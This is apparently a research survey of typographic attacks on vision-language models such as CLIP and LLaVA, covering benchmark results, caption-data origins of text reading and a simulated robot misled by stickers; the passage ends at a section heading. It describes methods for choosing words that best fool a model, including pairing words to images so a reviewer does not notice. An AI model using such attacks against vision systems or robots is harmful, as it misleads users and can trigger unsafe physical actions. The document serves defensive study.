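# Typographic and text–image conflict effects in vision-language models

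## How these models turn a picture into an answer

In 2021, OpenAI researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, their model for matching pictures with words, identified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and said it requires only pen and paper.

A typographic attack creates a text–image conflict, a picture whose visible words name something other than what it shows. Words that are part of the picture's pixels, rather than typed by a user, are called rendered text. A picture is congruent when its rendered text agrees with what it shows and incongruent when it doesn't. Text dominance is the tendency to follow the text on incongruent pictures. It may be related to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells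 another colour.

Vision-language models connect pictures with language, and the effect appears in two families of them. CLIP and its relatives score how well a picture fits a text. Chat models take a picture and a typed question and write an answer. Some chat models use an image encoder taken from CLIP, so the way CLIP represents a picture also affects their answers.

### Matching pictures with captions

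*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Pictures and texts share one space, so a picture's arrow can point in nearly the same direction as a caption's.

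The angle between two arrows measures how well they match. If f is the embedding of a picture and g the embedding of a text, their cosine similarity is

s = f·g / (|f| |g|)

Here f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the arrows' directions. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a smaller angle between the arrows.

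Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from the public internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write many different things alongside a picture. They then tried an easier task, matching each picture in a batch to its text. Training on this task was about four times as efficient as training a network to predict a caption's words in no particular order.

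Each training batch held 32,768 pairs. CLIP computes the similarity of every picture with every text in the batch, which gives a square grid with the true pairs on its diagonal. Write s_ij for the similarity of picture i with text j, and a for a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss for picture i, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log [ exp(a·s_ii) / Σ_j exp(a·s_ij) ]

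The image-to-text loss term is small when a picture's own text scores far above all the others. A second term compares each text with every picture in the same way, and the total loss averages the two. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes apart those of about 1.07 billion mismatched pairs per batch.

Any feature of a picture that helps to pick out its caption lowers this loss, whether or not the feature belongs to an object. If the caption repeats a word visible in the picture, the shape of that word is as useful as the shape of the object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) notes that Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that the model was learning to read.

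After training, CLIP can use the same comparison to classify pictures. A user supplies candidate labels, CLIP embeds each one, and the label most similar to the picture is the answer. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on those particular labels. Radford and colleagues usually put the label into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}", because captions in the training data were rarely single words. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples.

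To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP applies a function called softmax. For label k among the candidates,

p_k = exp(a·s_k) / Σ_j exp(a·s_j)

An invented example shows how small a change can reverse the answer. Suppose the labels are "apple" and "iPod", and the scale factor is 100, the highest value that Radford and colleagues allowed. A photograph of a plain apple has a similarity of 0.27 with "apple" and 0.22 with "iPod". After scaling, the difference is 5, and since e⁵ is about 148, the softmax gives "apple" about 99%. Adding the "iPod" note changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.28. The difference is now 4 in favour of "iPod", and since e⁴ is about 55, the softmax gives "iPod" about 98%. The picture's arrow has turned less than two degrees away from "apple" and less than four degrees towards "iPod".

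The 98% is relative to the other labels, and its size depends heavily on the scale factor. Changing the factor doesn't change which label scores highest. Radford and colleagues started training with a factor of about 14, at which the same similarities would have given 67% for "apple" before the note and 64% for "iPod" after it.

The list of labels also affects the result, because the softmax divides 100% among only the labels the user supplies. With only "apple" and "iPod" available, CLIP cannot return "an apple with a note that says iPod". If the invented example included that label, with a similarity of 0.31, it would take about 95%. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, ran a similar test on a picture of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it. CLIP did not separate the animal from the lettering when the options simply named a dog or a cat, but it did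 when they also mentioned the written word. They concluded that the encoder had extracted both the animal and the word, and that the short list of options caused the failure. This is a good reason not to say that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod, but adding such labels is less useful in practice because whoever writes them has to expect the lettering.

### Patches, the class token and attention heads

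Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP. Five used a ResNet, a kind of convolutional network, as the image encoder, and three used a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had shown that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can process a picture by cutting it into square patches and treating the patches like words. A picture of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. The largest CLIP transformer uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches.

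The network flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix to obtain a vector. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position. A patch with the stem of the "P" in "iPod" goes through the same multiplication as a patch of apple skin, and CLIP has no separate program for recognising characters.

The network places one more learned vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. This token corresponds to no part of the picture. After the last layer, its state serves as a summary of the whole picture, which CLIP projects into the shared space to get the embedding f. Since the class token starts out the same for every picture, any information in its final state about the apple or the note must come from the patches.

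Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. For each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with the keys of all positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sends the weighted average of the values to that position. If the class token's query matches the keys of the patches with lettering, the head moves information from the lettering into the class token. Another head may move information from the patches that show fruit.

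A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their combined output to what each position already held. It then passes each position separately through a small network and adds that result too. The "Large" transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers with 16 heads each, 384 heads in total. Because the outputs are added, researchers can measure how much a single head contributed to the class token and test how the answer changes without it.

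### From encoder to chat model

A chat model must produce sentences, which CLIP cannot do. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that joins a vision encoder to a language model through a simple connector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats LLaVA as a minimal template for systems built around a language model.

The vision encoder in LLaVA is a CLIP transformer. LLaVA takes the vectors of the separate patches from it, so the language model receives far more than the single summary that CLIP compares with labels. The connector is a learned matrix W that converts the patch vectors Z into vectors H of the size the language model uses for words:

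H = W·Z

The language model, Vicuna in the original version, receives H together with the embedded words of the question. It generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the picture vectors, the question and the answer so far. Later versions replace the matrix with a small multi-layer network, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) explains. Other designs use more elaborate connectors.

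Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only W, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, so that the language model could use the picture vectors as input. They then adjusted W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so LLaVA kept CLIP's way of representing lettering. Both stages trained the model to assign high probability to the target answer, and neither had a separate objective for pictures whose words contradict their contents.

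Rendered text can therefore determine the answer at two points. In the encoder, the lettering may change the patch vectors so much that little evidence of the apple reaches the connector. The language model may also write "iPod" even if the vectors carry information about both the apple and the word.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words and had models choose between the object and the word. All the LLaVA models they tested share one CLIP encoder. Used alone as a zero-shot classifier, that encoder chose the object for 34% of the 1,162 pictures. Four LLaVA models built on it chose the object for between 39.5% and 84.9% of the pictures, and the one with the largest language model did best. The shared encoder cannot explain this 45-point spread, so much of it must come from the language models or from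 how their developers trained them.

Westerhoff and colleagues nevertheless think that the weakness carries over from the encoder, and the low scores of the smaller LLaVA models fit that view. Their most direct test was inconclusive. They gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the attacks better on its own, and kept the language model, training data and training procedure the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell. They call the experiment preliminary, and a poor match between the new encoder and the old training recipe could have hidden a benefit. For now, we cannot tell from a chat model's wrong answer at which of the two points the text overrode the image.

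### Measuring the effect

Researchers report text dominance in several ways. The simplest is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on pictures without misleading text minus accuracy on the same pictures with it, in percentage points. In the test by Westerhoff and colleagues, the accuracy of the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, a drop of about 65 points. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the encoder did worse than chance. It chose the written word about twice as often as the object.

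The attack success rate measures how often adding text makes a model answer wrongly, counting only pictures it answers correctly without the text. Researchers can also calculate the rate over all pictures, as Westerhoff and colleagues do, or count only wrong answers that match the written word. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same counting rule.

A third measure sorts the answers to incongruent pictures by whether they follow the text, the picture or neither. It suits chat models that answer freely. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models colour words in conflicting ink and needed a fourth category for answers that name both the word and the ink (*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*). In a test with two options, by contrast, every error counts as following the text, even if it has another cause.

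These measures can rank the same models differently. The table gives invented results for three models on 100 pictures. In these results, a model gets a picture right with the text only if it also gets it right without the text.

| Model | Correct without text | Correct with text | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate | Answers following text / picture / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 points | 40% | 40 / 60 / 0 |
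| B | 100 | 60 | 40 points | 40% | 10 / 60 / 30 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 50% | 30 / 30 / 40 |

Model C has the smallest accuracy drop but the highest attack success rate, because it gave only 60 correct answers before the note was added and then got half of those wrong. Models A and B have identical scores, but their wrong answers differ. All 40 of model A's wrong answers repeat the word on the note, while 30 of model B's 40 are unrelated to that word. Those 30 errors could have happened because the note hid part of the object.

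The right comparison picture can rule out that last explanation. Westerhoff and colleagues made their clean pictures by leaving the sticky note in place and covering the writing with the note's own colour. The note therefore hides the same part of the scene in both versions, and only the word differs.

Researchers can also score reading and seeing with separate questions. Teker and colleagues scored CLIP once with labels for the written word and once with labels for the ink colour, so the two accuracies need not add up to 100%. High accuracy on the word labels shows that CLIP can read the word, but text dominance appears only in the ink test, when CLIP picks the colour that the word spells.

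## How often a written word overrides the object in CLIP

The first measurements, by Goh and colleagues, date from March 2021. Alec Radford had suggested attacking CLIP with misleading words after the model was found to use text to classify pictures, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests. The team put handwritten labels with the wrong names on several everyday objects, and the labels often changed CLIP's answer. Labeling objects by hand could not produce enough pictures to measure how often this happens, so the team wrote a program that added a word to photographs from ImageNet's validation set, in the same font and at the same eight places each time.

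One of these photographs shows a chihuahua. Without text, CLIP gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5%, the highest of any ImageNet class, followed by "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. With "pizza" written across the picture eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

Goh and colleagues then measured success rates on 1,000 photographs. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on an encoder's output with labelled examples, so this test did not involve typed labels. The probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before they added text. They counted an attack as successful if the probe ranked the target class first after they added text, and excluded photographs it had already put in that class.

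| Text written on the picture | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Only "shark" repeats part of its target's name. The other three texts work by association, and Goh and colleagues found them by looking for multimodal neurons, units that respond both to a thing and to writing connected with it. They found "shark", "pizza", "iPod" and several other words by trying short ImageNet class names and keeping the effective ones. Because the words in the table were selected for their effectiveness, an ordinary word would have a lower rate. The table shows that a few words can control CLIP's answer on most pictures, but it doesn't measure how much a random note in a photograph matters.

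### Handwritten notes in real photographs

Westerhoff and colleagues came closer to answering that with SCAM (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models), the set of sticky-note photographs they used to test LLaVA. Nine contributors took the pictures indoors and outdoors with nine different smartphones, and each wrote the notes in their own handwriting. The words include "knife", "honey" and road-sign phrases such as "no left turn".

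The 1,162 pictures contain 660 kinds of object and 206 written words or phrases, in 1,147 different combinations. The largest earlier collection of real photographs, RTA-100, had almost as many pictures but only 100 kinds of object and 100 words. With so many combinations, a few words with unusually strong effects are less likely to determine the result.

Each photograph has three versions: one with the handwritten word, one with the blank note described earlier, and one in which Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard computer font and the original ink colour. They averaged the embedding of each of the two labels, the object and the written word, over 32 phrasings, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock", so that the result did not depend on one wording.

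Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with the handwritten word and 36 points with the printed one. The handwriting average includes 13 encoders whose accuracy changed by less than two points, and without them the average drop is about 30 points. These 13 had processed only about 13 million or 128 million picture–text examples, while the most heavily trained encoders had processed more than 30 billion. Even on the blank notes, the weakest of the 13 chose correctly between two labels only 73% of the time. The words didn't mislead these encoders, probably because the encoders had not learned to read.

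OpenAI's own CLIP models are at the other extreme. The largest ResNet version's score fell from 99.0% to 32.0%, the lowest of all 99 encoders on the handwritten notes. OpenAI's models did much worse than other encoders of similar size, so results for the original CLIP overstate the problem for the whole family.

### Differences between encoders

Westerhoff and colleagues looked for the cause of these differences by holding some features of the encoders fixed. They first compared ten ViT-B/16 vision transformers that the OpenCLIP project (an open-source effort to retrain CLIP) had trained on different datasets. All ten scored above 97% on the blank notes and between 68.4% and 91.8% on the notes with handwriting.

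Some of this range comes from the amount of training, because the runs on the largest datasets also processed many more examples. Several of the encoders, however, processed the same number of examples from CommonPool, a large collection of image–text pairs from the web, which their developers had filtered in different ways or not at all. The encoder trained on the unfiltered collection chose the object on 88.7% of the handwritten notes. The score was 91.8% when the developers kept only pairs whose text overlapped with ImageNet class names, and 71.2% when they kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that filtering with OpenAI's CLIP passed its weakness on to the new encoder.

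More training can also make an encoder easier to mislead. When the same transformer was trained on the extra-large version of another dataset, DataComp, instead of the large one, its accuracy rose from 98.2% to 99.1% on blank notes but fell from 80.1% to 68.4% on handwritten ones, a decline that testing only on blank notes would miss.

Westerhoff and colleagues also report that vision transformers resist the words better than ResNets, citing average scores of 43.6% for OpenAI's four transformers and 35.8% for its five ResNets. Most of this gap comes from one transformer, ViT-B/32, which scored 60.8%. The other three average 37.9%, only 2.1 percentage points above the ResNets.

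ViT-B/32 cuts pictures into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the other three use patches of 16 or 14. Westerhoff and colleagues found that encoders with smaller patches generally show larger effects. Their full results allow six comparisons between transformers that differ in patch size but share the same model size and training data. The figures are the percentages of handwritten notes on which each encoder chose the object.

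| Training data | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.8 | 39.7 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.9 | 60.8 |
| DataComp, extra-large | 79.3 | 68.4 |
| LAION-2B | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| LAION-400M | 63.5 | 68.9 |

In five of the six pairs, the encoder with smaller patches followed the written word more often, by 5 to 21 points. Smaller patches preserve more of each letter's shape, which would make a note easier to read. The pattern does not always hold, since the LAION-400M pair was an exception.

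SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss, did better than CLIP when trained on the same data, averaging 75.8% to CLIP's 69.0%. But each average covers only two encoders, and the smaller SigLIP model was just one point ahead of its CLIP counterpart. The number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) made no visible difference across the 99 encoders.

In chat models, the size of the language model seems to matter more. Google's Gemma 3 chose the object on 58.1% of the notes with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. Larger models don't always score higher, however. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored 71.0%, below the 84.9% of a LLaVA model with 34 billion. The best results came from two commercial models whose sizes are not public, GPT-4o (2024) with 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) with 91.1%.

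The undertrained encoders resisted the notes because they failed to read them. That does not explain the resistance of the larger language models, which also improved LLaVA's scores on tests of reading text in pictures. Something in the larger models must have helped them use the lettering less when the question was about the object.

### When a word overtakes the object

The similarity scores from the previous section help to explain why the same encoder follows some words and ignores others. Let s_o be the picture's similarity with the object's label and s_w its similarity with the word's label, both measured before anyone adds the text. The object then has a lead of

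L = s_o − s_w

Suppose the text lowers the object's similarity by a and raises the word's similarity by b. The word overtakes the object when

a + b > L

In the invented apple example, the combined change of 0.09 exceeded the object's lead of 0.05, so the answer changed. An attack can succeed because the text has a strong influence or because the object had only a small lead.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture. They did not vary the size of the note while keeping the scene fixed, so photographs with large notes may also differ from the rest in other ways. But Cheng and colleagues, who varied the size of printed text directly, found the same trend.

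Legibility probably matters too, since printed words misled the encoders more often than handwritten ones. Among encoders that scored above 90% on blank notes, the handwriting misled the average encoder on 359 pictures. The printed word misled it on 341 of those and on another 154 where the handwriting had not. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that researchers can use printed words as a stand-in for real notes. The overlap supports this for finding vulnerable pictures, but a test with printed words would overstate the effect of handwriting on these encoders by about ten percentage points.

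Chat models showed a small difference in the other direction. Handwriting misled them on an average of 325 pictures and print on 297. Legibility can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, print should have misled chat models more too.

### The choice of word and picture

In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) compared the effects of all 579 single-word ImageNet class names. They wrote each word at eight places, as Goh and colleagues had done, on each of 30,940 ImageNet photographs that an OpenCLIP model had classified correctly. The model then chose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

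Success varied widely from word to word. Wang and colleagues called a word highly effective if the model answered with it for more than 20% of the pictures, and minimally effective if the model did so for less than 5%. The weakest text in the 2021 table reached 36%. The two studies used different models and classifiers, but comparing them gives some idea of how much the early results depended on the choice of words.

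The success of Wang and colleagues' attacks also depended on the picture. Attacks succeeded less often when the model had given the correct class a high probability before the text was added, and more often when the clean picture already had a high similarity to the added word. Both results fit the inequality above, because a high probability usually means the correct class has a large lead, and a word that already resembles the picture starts with a score closer to that of the correct class.

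Wang and colleagues used this to plan an attack on a whole set of pictures. They allowed each word only once because they assumed that a person or program checking the pictures would flag repeated words. They drew five sets of 579 photographs and compared several ways of pairing each set with the 579 words. Giving each picture the most similar word still available raised the success rate by 21% over random pairing. Giving the most effective words to the pictures the model classified most confidently barely beat random pairing, so a word's average effectiveness was a poor guide to its effect on a particular picture.

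The most effective attack word for a picture is not always one that a person would guess. The method picked "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, for a dragonfly, "ballplayer" for a baseball, and "sidewinder", a snake, for a pizza. CLIP scores some unrelated things as similar, and an attacker who can run the model can search for these pairs. SCAM used words unrelated to the object and did not match them to pictures in this way, so carefully chosen words could probably cause a drop of more than 26 points.

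Wang and colleagues also tried the pairs they found with CLIP on InstructBLIP, a chat model with a similar encoder. They printed the word once, in a white strip at the top of the picture, and asked the model to choose between the object and the word. Adding the word reduced accuracy from 62% to 49% with random pairs and from 63% to 39% with matched ones. The starting scores are almost equal, so the matched options weren't harder to tell apart before the text appeared. But guessing would have scored 50%, and starting scores so close to that make it hard to measure how often words override what the model recognises.

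All these figures depend on the list of possible answers. An added label can take first place from the object or the written word, but it can't move either of them into first place. With 1,000 labels instead of two, an encoder tested on SCAM would therefore choose neither the correct object nor the written word more often than it did. Wang and colleagues found that a considerable number of attacks made the model choose a third class, neither the object nor the word, which is an error that a test with two labels can't reveal. Labels that mention the writing can also change the result, as the picture of the cat with "dog" written on it showed.

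### A household robot that picks up the wrong thing

In a robot, a wrong label can lead to a wrong action. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this in simulated homes, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They printed the object's name on a sticker and put it on a surface along the robot's route, closer to the start than the object was.

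Iranmanesh and Liu built the test on HomeRobot, a standard simulated robot that locates and names objects with a detector called DETIC. Written words don't mislead DETIC, so they added CLIP to the system. DETIC still located the objects, but CLIP compared a cropped picture of each one with the name of the goal. If the most similar object scored above 0.28, the robot treated it as the goal and stored the label in a three-dimensional map of the home. The robot did not check the label again before picking the object up.

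Because of this design, the results don't apply to HomeRobot as its developers released it. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that their version represents other robots that rely on CLIP or similar encoders. They report that written words also misled EmbCLIP, an existing agent that uses CLIP to navigate, but they give no success rate for it.

Without stickers, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 test runs, and in another 49 it failed only when it tried to put the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used only these 59 runs because in the rest they could not have separated the effect of a sticker from the robot's ordinary failures.

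With a sticker in the scene, the robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of the 59 runs (68%). In 7 of the 10 runs it had completed without the sticker, it delivered the wrong item to the destination. In 33 of the other 49, it carried the wrong item to the destination but failed to put it down, the same failure as without the sticker.

In 37 of the 40 cases, the wrong item was the sticker itself. CLIP matched the written name of an object as if it were the object, but unlike the picture of the apple with the "iPod" note, the crop contained no other object. In the other three cases, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife. The crop around the knife included some of the lettering, CLIP's score exceeded the threshold, and the robot picked up the knife. Only these three cases show lettering overriding a visible object, though they involve the most dangerous item.

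In the 19 runs where the attack failed, the sticker never scored above 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute the low scores to the viewing angle, objects in front of the sticker and crops that missed the text. The correct objects in runs without stickers and the stickers that fooled the robot both scored between 0.28 and 0.30, so a threshold high enough to reject the stickers would also have rejected the real objects.

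## How CLIP learned to read from web captions

CLIP matched the stickers in the robot's path with the names of objects, although OpenAI never gave it a separate reading task. It probably learned to read from its training data. Web captions often repeat words visible in their pictures, and a model can match such a picture with its caption by reading alone. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) calls these "parrot captions" and traces their effect from a public dataset to the models trained on it.

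### Why reading lowers the loss

One of the captions they found is "Wine Sense: The Art of Appreciating Wine by Steve Shipley", and the picture shows the same words. Suppose this pair is in a training batch of 32,768 pairs. A model that gives every caption the same score assigns the correct one a probability of 1 in 32,768, so its loss for the picture is ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Now suppose 32 captions in the batch mention wine, and the model recognizes that the picture is related to wine. If it divides the probability equally among those 32, the loss falls to ln 32, or about 3.5. A model that reads the title can pick out the correct caption, and its loss is close to zero.

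The loss formula also shows what happens to object recognition on such a pair. Training raises the similarity s_ii between picture i and its own caption with a force proportional to

a(1 − p_ii)

where a is the scale factor and p_ii is the softmax probability of the correct caption. When the lettering alone brings p_ii close to 1, this force almost disappears. The pair then gives the model little reason to learn what a bottle or a glass looks like.

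### Counting the repeated words

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Lin and colleagues examined LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned web pictures used to train many of the OpenCLIP models. They ran optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in pictures, on 1.99 billion of them. They then compared the words in each picture with the words in its caption. If C is the set of different words in the caption and T the set that the software found in the picture, the overlap is

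|C ∩ T| / |C|

For a picture captioned "Flute is my super power Tote Bag", the software found the first five words in the picture. The caption has seven words, so the overlap is 5/7, or 71%. Lin and colleagues call this measure an intersection over union, but their algorithm divides only by the number of caption words, so extra text in the picture doesn't lower the result.

The software found text in 54.6% of the pictures. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words also appeared in its picture, or 28.2% if we count only pictures with text. These figures count only exact matches, so they miss any word the software misspelled. When Lin and colleagues also accepted words with similar spelling, the average across all pictures rose to 30.5%. The true share is probably between 15.4% and 30.5%, since loose matching can also pair different words that look alike.

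Their paper gives conflicting figures for how many captions repeat at least one word of the text in the picture. The introduction puts it at over 90%, while the conclusion describes almost half of all captions as biased towards repeating text. The counts in the paper's table come to about 61% of the pictures with text, or 33% of all pictures. The table is the better source because it gives the underlying numbers and agrees with the paper's discussion of them. Even 61% may overstate the problem, because the algorithm doesn't exclude common words, so a caption counts even if the only word it shares with the picture is "the".

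Short captions give more weight to each word they repeat from the picture. Lin and colleagues also checked MMC4, a dataset that places pictures within longer passages of web text. Half of its pictures contained text, but only 2.9% of the words in the accompanying passages also appeared in the pictures. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that single-sentence captions dominate the training data of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. It also reports that these models' text encoders depend heavily on the first words of a caption, and that retrieval got worse when uninformative sentences came first. A caption that opens with a book title or slogan from the picture therefore puts the repeated words where the encoder relies on them most, although nobody has shown that this makes CLIP read more.

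### Erasing the words

Even when a word appears in both a picture and its caption, CLIP may not use it to match them. Lin and colleagues tested this by erasing the text from the LAION-2B pictures and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels (inpainting). They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to measure how similar each picture was to its original caption. Because inpainting can damage other parts of a picture, they also made control versions by erasing areas with the shape of another picture's text.

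| Version of the pictures with text | Mean similarity with the caption |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.334 |

Erasing all text lowered the mean score by 0.038, and erasing random areas lowered it by 0.010, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the text. Erasing only the words shared with the caption had almost the same effect, and the control for that test hardly changed the score, so these words account for most of the advantage.

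Pictures that never had text averaged 0.322. The pictures with text scored higher than that before the text was erased and lower afterward. The effect varied, though, and some pictures scored higher without their text. In one of them, the name "EMILY" on a bag had interfered with CLIP's processing of the rest of the picture.

### Training with and without text pictures

The erasure test shows that trained models use the words. To test whether models learn this from their training data, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, with the same settings each time. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on 12 million image–text pairs.

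| Training pictures | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | ResNet-50, mean of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pictures without text | 40.9 | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| Random sample | 36.0 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| Only pictures with text | 12.9 | 12.9 | 21.8 |

Lin and colleagues measured reading by printing common caption words on blank backgrounds and calculating the similarity between each picture and its word. The models trained only on pictures containing text scored highest. The team repeated the experiment with three million image-caption pairs from another dataset, CC12M. The mean similarity for a ResNet-50 was 0.121 when it was trained on pictures without text, 0.186 on a random sample and 0.220 on only pictures with text. Since only the selection of training pictures changed, this is good evidence that pictures containing text teach CLIP to read.

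The loss of ImageNet accuracy is harder to interpret. Pictures with text include posters, book covers and slides, so a model trained only on them sees fewer ordinary photographs of objects, whether or not it learns to read. Lin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 12 million pictures that all contained text but whose captions repeated none of it. It reached 34.9%, almost as much as with the random sample. When at least 30% of the words in each caption also appeared in the picture, accuracy fell to 5.5%. So text in a picture does little harm unless the caption repeats it. But the two sets of pictures may also differ in subject, because a caption is more likely to repeat the title of a book than a watermark on a holiday photograph.

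Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *T-MARS* by adding text to pictures. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added five kinds of image-caption pairs. For the first three, they made a version of each extra photograph without text, one with unrelated text and one with text from its own caption. For the fourth, they printed the caption's title on an unrelated picture, so only the printed words connected the picture to the caption. For the fifth, they paired the caption with the wrong picture.

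Each type of pair was scored by the change in accuracy on a ten-class test per million pairs added. The original photographs helped by about the same amount whether they had no text (+0.23), unrelated text (+0.24) or text from the caption (+0.27). Pairs in which the picture matched the caption only through its lettering lowered accuracy (−0.89) slightly more than pairs with the wrong picture (−0.80), so for recognising objects they were about as harmful as labelling errors.

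Before testing the three versions of the photographs, Maini and colleagues had to add pairs in which only the lettering in the picture matched the caption to the starting data. Without these pairs, the model easily ignored the lettering. This suggests that CLIP learns to read mainly from such pairs, and much less from pictures whose lettering names something also shown, such as a wine bottle with "wine" on its label. The experiment was small, though, and a model trained on billions of pairs might learn from both.

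### What a model loses when it cannot read

Removing pictures that contain text also has a drawback. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, on selections of three million pairs, then fine-tuned it for each task. They tested it on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in a picture, and on VQAv2, whose questions are mostly about visible things.

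| Training pictures | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only pictures without text | 13.7% | 71.2% |
| Random sample | 15.4% | 71.1% |
| Only pictures with text | 19.1% | 68.9% |

Training on text pictures raised the TextVQA score, which measures reading, by 5.4 points and lowered the VQAv2 score by 2.3, compared with training without them. The difference was larger in a test of captioning pictures that contain text, where BLIP scored 92.1 on a standard measure after training on text pictures only and 41.5 after training without them. More text did not always improve reading, however. When Lin and colleagues used only the pairs whose similarity depended most on the lettering, the TextVQA score fell to 18.4% and the VQAv2 score to 64.2%.

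### How CLIP's scores pass reading on

Dataset builders often use an existing CLIP model to decide which web pairs to keep. LAION-2B excludes pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28. The average image with text scored 0.056 above this threshold, but would have scored only 0.017 above it with the text erased. Filtering with a CLIP model that can read therefore favours parrot captions, which repeat the text in the image, and gives the next model trained on the data more examples from which to learn reading.

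The makers of CC12M selected its image-caption pairs by rules, without CLIP. Lin and colleagues found text in 37.1% of its pictures, and 6.2% of its caption words appeared in the pictures, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so CLIP filtering may not explain the whole gap.

High similarity scores can also be a poor sign of data quality. Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three million image-caption pairs whose similarity had fallen by at least 0.3 when they erased the text in the images. These pairs had a high mean score of 0.376, but the model reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A model trained on pairs whose similarity rose after the erasure reached 18.1%, although those pairs had a lower mean score of 0.319.

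The most direct evidence that filtering makes models easier to mislead comes from the sticky-note tests by Westerhoff and colleagues. Filtering with OpenAI's CLIP lowered a ViT-B/16's score on handwritten notes by about 18 points. The larger ViT-L/14 dropped nearly as much, from 74.7% without the filter to 57.6% with it, although it scored 99.5% on blank notes in both cases.

A second filter, based on LAION's recipe, had a less consistent effect. It lowered the smaller encoder's accuracy by about 9 points but left the larger one at 74.9%. LAION's recipe scores pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while the stricter filter used ViT-L/14, which follows written words more often. That may be why LAION's recipe passed on less of the weakness, but the recipe also removes non-English captions, which could explain the difference too.

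Models can learn to read without such a filter. On the blank-background test, a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs averaged 0.338, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Filtering seems to strengthen a tendency to read that models already learn from ordinary web captions.

### Masking the text before filtering

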